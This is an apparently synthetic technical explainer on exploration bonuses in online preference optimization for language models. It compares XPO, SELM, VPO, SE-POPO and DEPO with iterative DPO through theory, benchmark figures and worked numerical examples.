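# Measured gains from exploration bonuses in online preference optimization

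## What is being compared?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person, or a second model standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the language model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. Developers do this after training the model to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tuning it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They use comparisons because raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one accurately, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024).

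In online preference optimization, the model being trained writes the responses itself over several rounds, so the comparisons depend on what it happens to write. Most methods rely on the randomness of sampling to vary the responses, which *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. Some add an exploration bonus, a term in the training objective meant to push the model towards responses it has seldom tried. Headline figures often measure the whole gain from online training, not just the part the bonus adds.

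### From comparisons to a loss

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Whatever supplies the verdict (people, a reward model, a stronger language model) is the preference oracle. Most of this work assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two rewards:

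$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Human preferences don't follow this formula exactly, but researchers treat it as a useful approximation.

Training should raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from its starting point, which in most set-ups is the SFT model. That starting point is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective for the trained model $\pi$ is

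$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence is the average, over the model's own responses, of the log of how much likelier $\pi$ makes them than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The penalty has two purposes. Any estimate of the reward is reliable only near the kind of text on which it rests, and a model free of the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If one response has a reward one unit higher than another, the best model multiplies its relative odds by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

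Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), runs this solution backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the model: it equals $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model and the reference model:

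$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. After some updates, the model gives −115 and −112, so the log-ratios are +5 and −2. Multiplying them by $\beta$ gives 0.5 and −0.2, a gap of 0.7. Since $\sigma(0.7)$ is 0.67, the loss has fallen to 0.40. If the model had moved the other way, to a gap of −0.7, the loss would be 1.10.

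The gap also determines how much this pair affects the next update. The pair's gradient has a weight of 0.50 at the start, 0.33 once the gap is 0.7, and 0.67 if the gap is −0.7, so pairs that the model orders wrongly count for more. The preferred response in this example began 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one and is still about 20 times less likely after the improvement, because the loss measures only movement relative to the reference model. The loss includes only responses that have been sampled and labelled.

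Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older method for optimizing the same objective. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, the KL penalty is subtracted from the score, and a policy-gradient update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This usually requires holding four models in memory: the language model, a value network that predicts scores, the reward model and the reference model. Dong and colleagues chose DPO partly to avoid this memory use and the tuning PPO requires. PPO always trains on the model's own fresh responses, but the reward model can be fitted just once, on old preference labels.

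### One round of iterative online DPO

Plain DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, and gets no new labels from the oracle. As training changes the model, its responses drift away from those in the data. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic run in which the trained model's probabilities exceeded the initial model's by an average factor of more than $e^{25}$, roughly 70 billion. Labels collected before such a shift provide little information about the responses the model writes after it.

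Iterative online DPO refreshes the data. One round goes as follows:

1. The current model (in the first round, the SFT model) writes two responses to each prompt in a new batch.
2. The oracle picks the better response in each pair.
3. The new pairs join all those from earlier rounds.
4. DPO runs on the enlarged data set, and the resulting model writes the responses for the next round.

Some papers use "online DPO" only for the version that updates after every pair or small batch, and call the version with a few large batches "iterative DPO". The experiments on bonuses mostly use large batches.

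### Offline or online, bonus or no bonus, random or selective labels

Three comparisons turn up in this literature, and it is easy to take one for another.

Comparing offline with online training measures the value of fresh data. Without using an exploration bonus, Dong and colleagues raised an SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 10.2 to 22.5 with offline DPO and to 31.3 with iterative DPO. The later *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), also without a bonus, finds iterative DPO consistently ahead, though it requires repeated generation and labelling.

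A test of the bonus keeps the online loop fixed and changes only the bonus weight. In the same set-up, Xie and colleagues compare their method, XPO, with iterative DPO, which amounts to XPO with that weight set to zero. They describe the bonus as a one-line code change, and Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* provides it in the TRL training library.

Selective labelling can change which pairs the oracle judges without changing the loss. Suppose a group has a budget of 5,000 judgements and its model has produced 50,000 candidate pairs. The group can label 5,000 pairs at random, or it can pick the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, for instance by fitting several reward models and finding where they disagree. The test is whether selective labelling does better than random labelling on the same budget.

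Only the bonus comparison and the labelling comparison measure explicit exploration. Plain iterative DPO already benefits from fresh data, but it can also include some exploration. The iterative run of Dong and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt (16 according to one passage in the paper), scored them all with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst instead of using two random responses. Xie and colleagues class this as heuristic exploration. Part of the 8.8-point gap between offline and iterative DPO may therefore come from this selection, which saves no scoring because the reward model has to judge every candidate.

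Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, supply a good example of how much the choice of baseline matters. Their headline figure for their bonus method, SELM, is a gain of 16.24 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-SFT. Their own results let a reader split it up:

| Training of Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Gain over the row above |
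|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.01 | |
| Then one round of offline DPO | 15.41 | 7.40 |
| Then three rounds of iterative DPO | 22.19 | 6.78 |
| The same three rounds with the bonus | 24.25 | 2.06 |

The bonus accounts for about an eighth of the headline. The proportion is nearly the same for their other starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it supplies 1.50 points of 11.75. (The 6.78 points for going online are not a pure measure of fresh responses either, since those rounds also brought in more training prompts.)

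### The usual test bed

Many of these experiments are based on the recipe of Dong and colleagues, who published their models, data and code. The recipe starts with Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training runs for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and the SFT model as the reference throughout. Each round continues from the previous round's weights, which halved the training time with no visible loss of quality. The oracle is a reward model of the same size, which the group trained on public preference data because human labels were too expensive.

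Other groups change parts of this setup. Xie and colleagues keep the starting model and the prompts but sample only two responses per prompt, and their oracle is a model that compares the two directly. Zhang and colleagues change more. They split UltraFeedback, a public set of 61,000 preference pairs, into three parts, rank one new response per prompt against the two already in the data, and reset the reference model after every round. Their oracle, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters.

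Using a model as the oracle makes labels cheap and consistent, but the trained model also learns the oracle's preferences, including its mistakes. Dong and colleagues found that their reward model was slightly biased towards longer answers, and that UltraRM-13B, a well-known alternative, was more biased.

### What the benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions typical of what users asked an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Judges of this kind tend to score longer answers higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the difference in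 length and the difficulty of the instruction, then setting the length term to zero and recomputing the win rate. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

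The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's corrected score from 23% to 29%, about three times the gain from SELM's bonus in the table above. The judge's configuration also affects scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model that none of these studies altered, scores 22.9 in the papers of Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, but 32.6 in that of Xie and colleagues. Scores are therefore a poor guide to which method is better unless they come from the same paper.

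Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, mostly technical problem-solving, which Li, Chiang and colleagues selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Each model's answers are compared with those of an older GPT-4. The judge grades each pair of answers on a five-point scale, once in each order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Li and colleagues also measured how often a benchmark separates two models, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. These figures are best read as upper limits for comparing two 8B models that differ only in a bonus term, because such models are much closer together than the 20 tested, which came from many developers.

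MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers out of 10, without comparing it to another model's answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that when GPT-4 compared answers in pairs, it agreed with human experts on 85% of clear verdicts, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement dropped to about 70% when the two models were close in quality, as they usually are in a test of an exploration bonus.

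A win rate can be computed with the training oracle instead of an outside judge. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) samples 64 responses to each held-out prompt and reports the average reward and the win rate against the starting model. With so many samples, this is a fairly precise measure of how well training has optimised its target. However, the starting model is a weak opponent, so win rates above 70% are common and can't be compared with AlpacaEval figures. And because the same reward model labels the training data and grades the results, a model that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors will also score well.

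## Why might random sampling not be enough?

Iterative online DPO learns only from responses that the current model writes. If the model almost never writes a good answer, the preference oracle has none to prefer, and nothing in the loss makes such answers more likely. Xie and colleagues proved that this failure can occur. Other groups have since proved that plain sampling can learn quickly without any bonus. These results are compatible because both depend on the KL coefficient β and on how often the reference model produces the responses worth learning.

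### A problem that online DPO fails to solve

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses. The good one has a reward of 1 and the poor one 1/2, so under the Bradley-Terry model the oracle prefers the good one 62% of the time. The reference model writes the good response with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is tiny when β is small. Online DPO adds one labelled pair per round.

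Training starts from the reference model, so both responses in the first pair are the poor one with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. Comparing a response with itself gives no training signal because the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, leaving a loss of ln 2 for every candidate model. The proof breaks this tie by keeping the current model, as gradient descent would, since the gradient is zero. The next round then starts from the same model, so the chance of drawing two poor responses $T$ times in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^{2T}$, or about 37% when $T = 1/(2\varepsilon)$.

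Proposition 2.1 in the XPO paper gives a case where random sampling is not enough. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the KL-regularized objective for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds.

| β | Chance that the reference model writes the good response | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
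| 0.05 | 8.2% | about 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | about 134,000 |

At β = 0.1, just outside the proposition's range, the formula gives fewer than two rounds.

A small β does not itself slow discovery, although the table may give that impression. The proof uses a different reference model for each β, and the good response is rarer in the models used with smaller values. If the reference model wrote the good response 1% of the time, online DPO would come across it after about 50 response pairs on average, whatever the value of β. The value of β determines whether a rare response is worth pursuing. Moving all the probability to a response that the reference model writes with probability $p$ incurs a KL penalty of $\beta \ln(1/p)$. In the example, the penalty is 1/8 and the gain in reward is nearly 1/2. With a large β, the penalty would outweigh the gain for any response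 that rare, so failing to find it would do no harm.

Xie and colleagues note that iterative DPO and offline DPO have the same weakness. With large batches, the total number of pairs is what matters. Fresh responses don't help if they are all the same poor response. An exploration bonus would help by moving the learner away from the reference model when the data don't distinguish it from the alternatives. The proof allows only two candidate models, so even a tiny bonus weight would then be enough to select the other one.

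### Coverability and XPO's guarantee

The example is hard for online DPO but easy in another sense. There are only two responses, and anyone who sampled each of them half the time would soon have the comparison that matters. Coverability is a measure of how easy a problem is in this sense. For a set $\Pi$ of candidate models, the coverability coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \sup_{x,y}\; \frac{d^{\pi}(x,y)}{\mu(x,y)}$$

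where $d^{\pi}(x,y)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ and getting response $y$ from model $\pi$, and $\mu$ is any distribution over prompts and responses. In words, choose the best single distribution to sample from, then find the largest factor by which any candidate model favours some response more than that distribution does. If 1,000 candidates each always gave a different response to one prompt, the best choice would be to sample the 1,000 responses equally, and the coefficient would be 1,000. If they all gave the same response, it would be 1.

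In the two-response problem, the coefficient is at most 2, however rarely the reference model writes the good response. If the reference model is used as $\mu$, the largest ratio at β = 0.01 is about 268,000. A bonus can help most when this ratio is much larger than the coefficient.

XPO relies on optimism, the principle of acting on the most favourable view of the rewards that the data still allow. Either that view is right and the model scores well, or it is wrong and the new comparison helps to correct it. Theorem 3.1 turns this into a bound. After $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, XPO's best model $\hat\pi$ satisfies

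$$J_\beta(\pi^{\star}_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

Here $J_\beta$ is the KL-regularized objective, $\pi^{\star}_\beta$ is the model that maximizes it, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward, and ≲ hides a constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so it does not grow exponentially as β shrinks.

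The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the set of candidate models $\Pi$ contains the optimal model. It also assumes bounded density ratios, meaning that for every candidate and every response, the log of the ratio between the candidate's probability and the reference model's has absolute value at most $V_{\max}/\beta$. The oracle must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner must find the exact minimum of a loss that the bonus makes non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect this minimization to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, where the theorem's guaranteed benefit is largest.

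The theorem and the experiments also sample responses differently. The theorem takes one response from the current model and the other from a fixed model, such as the reference model, but Xie and colleagues drew both from the current model in their experiments. They warn that in general this choice can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the runs behind XPO's published scores. It also doesn't provide a usable bonus weight, because the weight in the theorem depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is very hard to estimate for a language model. The only general upper bounds on $C_{\text{cov}}$ are one that is exponential in 1/β and the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length.

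### Lopsided preferences

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is a serious weakness. If the oracle prefers one response to another 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts their rewards 4.6 apart, so the factor is at least 99², or about 9,800. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, which multiplies it by about 96 million. Questions with one correct answer produce preferences at least this lopsided. Earlier guarantees had the same exponential dependence, and Xie and colleagues regarded it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

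Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, traced the problem to the choice of opponent. A weak opponent loses to almost every response, so its losses provide little information about which response is best. Suppose the reference model's response has a reward of 0 and the current model is choosing between responses with rewards of 5 and 6. Against the reference model's response, these win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling the two rates apart takes about 4,000 judgements of each (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). When the two are compared directly, the better response wins 73% of the time, and about 35 judgements are enough.

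SE-POPO, the method from Chen and colleagues, bounds the preference regret instead of trying to control errors in reward directly. In each round, the preference regret grows by the optimal model's win rate against a chosen sampler minus the current model's win rate against the same sampler. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this bound has no exponential factor. To convert the bound back into rewards, Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is no more than 1 above that of the sampler's response, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate.

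In the remaining case, the current model beats the sampler by more than 1, and SE-POPO replaces the sampler. It trains against the reference model for a while, makes the resulting model the new sampler, and starts again. A weak sampler is easy to improve on by a constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ repetitions produce one strong enough for the conversion to work. The number of comparisons required then grows as $R_{\max}^7$. Raising the reward range from 5 to 10 multiplies this number by 128, while the same change multiplies XPO's bound by about 485 million.

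The proof requires that preference probabilities be linear in known features (an appendix relaxes this), that the optimal model not be too far from the reference model in KL divergence, and that β shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 60,000 comparisons, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is about 0.004, well below the β of 0.1 in the usual recipe.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the choice of opponent affects iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current model gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model, while drawing one from the reference model gave 89.4%. The difference fits their argument but is small. Their table of average rewards for that round ranks the two setups in the opposite order, but two entries appear to have been swapped, judging by the paper's text and main results.

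### Guarantees without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analysed a learner with no optimism at all. In each round it fits a reward function to the data so far, treats the estimate as correct, and adopts the model that would be optimal for it under the KL penalty. It draws one response from that model and one from the reference model. This is close to XPO with a bonus weight of zero. Its regret, meaning its total shortfall over $T$ rounds, is at most of the order of

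$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(N T/\delta)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how complex that set is. Without the KL penalty, the best possible worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 32, but it only doubles $\log T$.

The good rate comes from the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal model can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. The reference model therefore covers every response the optimal model might produce, to within that factor, and passive exploration will eventually succeed. It may take a long time, though, because the factor is about 22,000 at the usual β of 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

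Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. The two-response problem suggests that some exponential factor is necessary, because greedy sampling can get stuck there in the same way as online DPO. In their simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism, but this can't settle the question because they used β = 1, where the theory predicts little difference.

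Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor and keep the regret polylogarithmic (of order $(\log T)^2/\beta$) by assuming that the learner already has a sampler whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. One response in each pair comes from the greedy model and the other from this sampler. They acknowledge that the assumption sets aside the problem of exploration, and suggest that mixing several language models or sampling temperatures might approximate it in practice. The bound is also loose, growing with at least the fifth power of the number of features, so 100 features contribute a factor of at least 10 billion.

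A lower bound from 2026 extends the negative result to methods that do without rewards. When preferences run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), no reward function can describe them. Some methods therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a model that no rival beats more than half the time once KL penalties are included. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) does this by sampling from a model that moves every round, and one might hope that the movement would supply enough exploration. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that it can fail to. With batches of size $n$, there is a problem in which INPO stays a constant distance from equilibrium through round $T$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

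$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

The chance of failure can still be 50% when $n(T+1)$ is as large as 19 at β = 0.05, about 33,500 at β = 0.02 and 9 billion at β = 0.01. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential dependence by adding a second sampler, which searches for opponents that expose poorly covered responses. The extra term in their loss makes the model's own recent responses more likely, so exploration comes from choosing which responses to compare, not from optimism in the loss.

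### Do typical experiments meet the conditions?

On this theory, a bonus matters when good responses are too rare to find with the available labels and β is small enough that they are still worth learning. Both conditions can be measured, at least roughly.

The argument about discovery in Proposition 2.1 depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β. XPO's own runs use the usual β of 0.1, which looks far too large for the trap at the proposition's gap of 1/2, but a larger gap can delay discovery at the same β. If the good response is better by 3, so that it wins 95% of comparisons, the same construction delays discovery for about 900 pairs. With a gap of 5, the delay is 134,000 pairs, more than twice the 60,000 prompts in the standard three rounds. At β = 0.1, a bonus is therefore unlikely to be needed to find slightly better chat answers, but it might be needed to find much better ones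 that the reference model almost never produces.

Coverage is probably good in most of these experiments. The reference model has already learned to follow instructions, and its ordinary samples often have the qualities the benchmarks reward (clear structure, completeness, the right length). These habits also carry over between prompts. If a useful style appears in 1% of responses, two samples for each of 20,000 prompts will include about 400 examples of it. The results are consistent with this explanation. In the two-response problem the model never leaves its starting point, whereas the plain DPO baseline of Xie and colleagues more than doubled its AlpacaEval 2 score in the first round.

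A group could check coverage by drawing perhaps 1,000 responses per prompt from the reference model, scoring them with the training oracle, and counting how many score as well as the final model's responses. Xie and colleagues don't report doing this. If one response in 20 is already that good, ordinary sampling will find good responses without a bonus. The theory gives more reason to expect a gain from a bonus on hard problems where the correct answer is rare and finding it for one prompt doesn't help much with the next.

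## How do the bonuses work, and do they favour the unexplored?

XPO, SELM and several related methods add nearly the same term to the DPO loss. This term makes ordinary responses from the reference model less likely, but it contains no measure of novelty. It comes from a calculation about rewards, and that calculation doesn't guarantee that the probability taken from ordinary responses will go to unexplored ones.

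### From optimism to a likelihood term

Preference data leave many reward functions possible. If the oracle has compared only responses A and B, the data constrain the gap between their rewards but provide no information about a third response, C. Among the reward functions that fit about equally well, an optimistic learner favours one under which the best achievable value is high:

$$\min_r\; \mathcal{L}(r) - \alpha V(r), \qquad V(r) = \max_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}$$

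Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons so far, $\alpha$ is the bonus weight, and $V(r)$ is the highest value the KL-regularized objective could reach if $r$ were the true reward. The formulas leave out the prompt to save space.

Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no prediction but raises $V$ by 10. A learner could increase its optimism without limit this way and still have no reason to try one response over another. A method therefore first has to fix the overall level of the rewards. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration distribution of responses, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$.

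DPO's substitution then removes the reward. If $\pi$ is the optimal model for $r$, every response satisfies $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + V(r)$. Averaging both sides over the calibration distribution makes the left side zero, which leaves

$$V(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reference model is fixed, so raising $V$ means lowering the average log-probability of the calibration responses. These responses are average by definition, so if the best value is high, better responses must exist elsewhere, and the optimal model would favour them.

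SELM fixes the level differently. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reference model's average reward from the value, and the same algebra gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SELM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)]$$

Xie and colleagues treat a response as a series of token choices and use the value function of that decision process. Their loss is almost the same:

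$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i)$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the response that the reference model, or another fixed sampler, contributed to pair $i$. Training minimises both losses, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes these log-probabilities down. With a minus sign, the same term would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

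### How the methods differ

| Method | Term added to the minimised loss | Responses it acts on | Effect on their likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | $\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$ | The reference model's, from every round so far | Lowers it |
| SELM | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y)]$ | The reference model's, with a new reference each round | Lowers it |
| VPO, online | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y)]$ | The calibration distribution's | Lowers it |
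| VPO, offline | $-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y)]$ | The calibration distribution's | Raises it |
| SE-POPO, in theory | $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\beta\Delta)]$ | The model's own and the sampler's | Lowers the sampler's relative to the model's own |
| DEPO, as printed | $-\alpha\sum_i \sigma\big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y'_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_i)} + b_i\big)$ | The sampler's | Raises it |
| GEB | $-\kappa\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u(\pi(y))]$, with $u$ decreasing | The reference model's | Lowers it |

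The bonus in VPO, the method of Cen and colleagues, changes sign depending on whether new labels are available. Online, the learner can test an optimistic guess, so VPO favours reward functions with a high best value. Offline it can't, so VPO favours those with a low best value. Even with the bonus, the online regret bound contains an exponential factor, $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters. With $C = 1$ and the usual β of 0.1, this factor is about 163,000.

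SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues' method, uses a preference-based bonus. In the table, $\Delta$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the model's own response minus that of the sampler's response, so the bonus is the probability, under the model's implicit reward, that its own response beats the sampler's. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bonus has less effect on training as it nears that limit, whereas the effect of a $\log \pi$ term does not fade.

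The implemented version of SE-POPO is less clear. Li and colleagues describe it as adding $\sigma(-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$ for reference responses to the DPO loss. Minimising that term would make those responses more likely, whereas the theoretical bonus makes them less likely. A sign error seems the best explanation, because Li and colleagues also follow Chen and colleagues in applying the bonus only to rejected responses, so that preferred ones don't lose likelihood. That precaution makes sense only if the term lowers likelihood.

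DEPO comes closest to measuring what is unexplored. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each response by averaging the reference model's internal activations over its tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. The difference between the two responses in a pair is a vector $\psi$. The uncertainty radius is

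$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small regularizer, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. Suppose $\lambda = \gamma = 1$ and the oracle has judged 99 pairs whose vectors all have length 1 and point the same way. A new pair in that direction has a radius of $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, while a pair at right angles to it has a radius of 1. COPO, a count-based method, uses a similar principle, with a bonus that shrinks as one over the square root of an estimated count of similar responses.

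In DEPO's theory, the radius is added to $\beta\Delta$ inside SE-POPO's sigmoid, and the average runs over fresh responses from the current model. The model can then raise the bonus by writing responses with a large radius. Fresh sampling is slow, so the implemented objective uses stored pairs instead. This has two consequences:

- The sampler's log-ratio has a minus sign in the theoretical bonus but a plus sign in the implemented one. As printed, the implemented bonus makes the sampler's past responses more likely.
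- The radius of a stored pair is a constant that training can't change. It affects the update only through the slope of the sigmoid.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues scale the radius to a typical value of 0.02, which changes the bonus's slope by at most about 2%. A misprint could explain the sign, but the 2% limit holds for either sign. Unless the code differs from the formula, most of DEPO's bonus acts on all pairs in much the same way, regardless of their uncertainty.

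### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model writes response A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. C is the best response, but it has never been shown to the oracle. The model has one adjustable score (a logit) for each response. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers $\log \pi(\text{A})$ reduces A's logit by $1 - \pi(\text{A})$ and raises each other logit by that response's probability. The table shows the result of one such step from the reference model, with the step size chosen to make the changes visible.

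| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.00% |
| After a step that lowers A | 40.7% | 58.3% | 1.02% |
| After a step that lowers B | 83.1% | 16.1% | 0.77% |
| After a step that lowers C | 65.3% | 34.4% | 0.22% |

Most of the probability taken from one common response goes to the other. C hardly gains when the bonus lowers A's probability, and it loses when the bonus lowers B's because A gains so much. On the rare occasions when the reference model produces C, the bonus cuts C's probability by more than three quarters. For small steps, these effects cancel exactly when weighted by how often the reference model produces each response. The average gradient of the XPO or SELM term is therefore zero at the start of training.

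The bonus takes effect once DPO has moved the model. On average, its step changes each logit in proportion to $\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Suppose the oracle has preferred A to B, and the model now gives them 70% and 29%, with C still at 1%. The bonus then raises A's logit by 0.10 times the step size, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. It therefore amplifies the changes DPO has already made, whether or not they were improvements.

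Zhang and colleagues see this amplification as an advantage. A response whose probability has grown has a high implicit reward, so in their account SELM explores selectively, whereas plain DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately. They support this with a theorem: the bonus lowers the likelihood of responses drawn from a distribution that minimises the implicit reward under a KL penalty. Working out that distribution gives

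$$\pi_\rho(y)\, e^{-\hat r_\rho(y)/\beta} = \pi_\rho(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\rho(y)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\pi_\rho$ is any candidate model and $\hat r_\rho$ is its implicit reward. The distribution is simply the reference model, so the theorem restates the loss and adds no evidence that the bonus picks out promising responses.

Minimising the loss exactly can give a very different result from taking a few gradient steps. Suppose A and B are the only responses in the comparisons and in the bonus term. The DPO loss then depends only on the odds of A against B. The model can keep those odds fixed while moving nearly all its probability to an unexplored response C, which lowers the bonus term without limit. In the theory behind XPO, only the cap on density ratios stops this. The exact minimiser therefore samples C, and XPO's guarantee relies on the learner finding that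 minimiser.

The bonus can also fall without any exploration. Up to a constant, SELM's term is the negative of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so training pushes this divergence up. A model that always answered A would make the divergence infinite, because B and C would have zero probability, but the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, would be only $\ln(1/0.6)$, or about 0.51.

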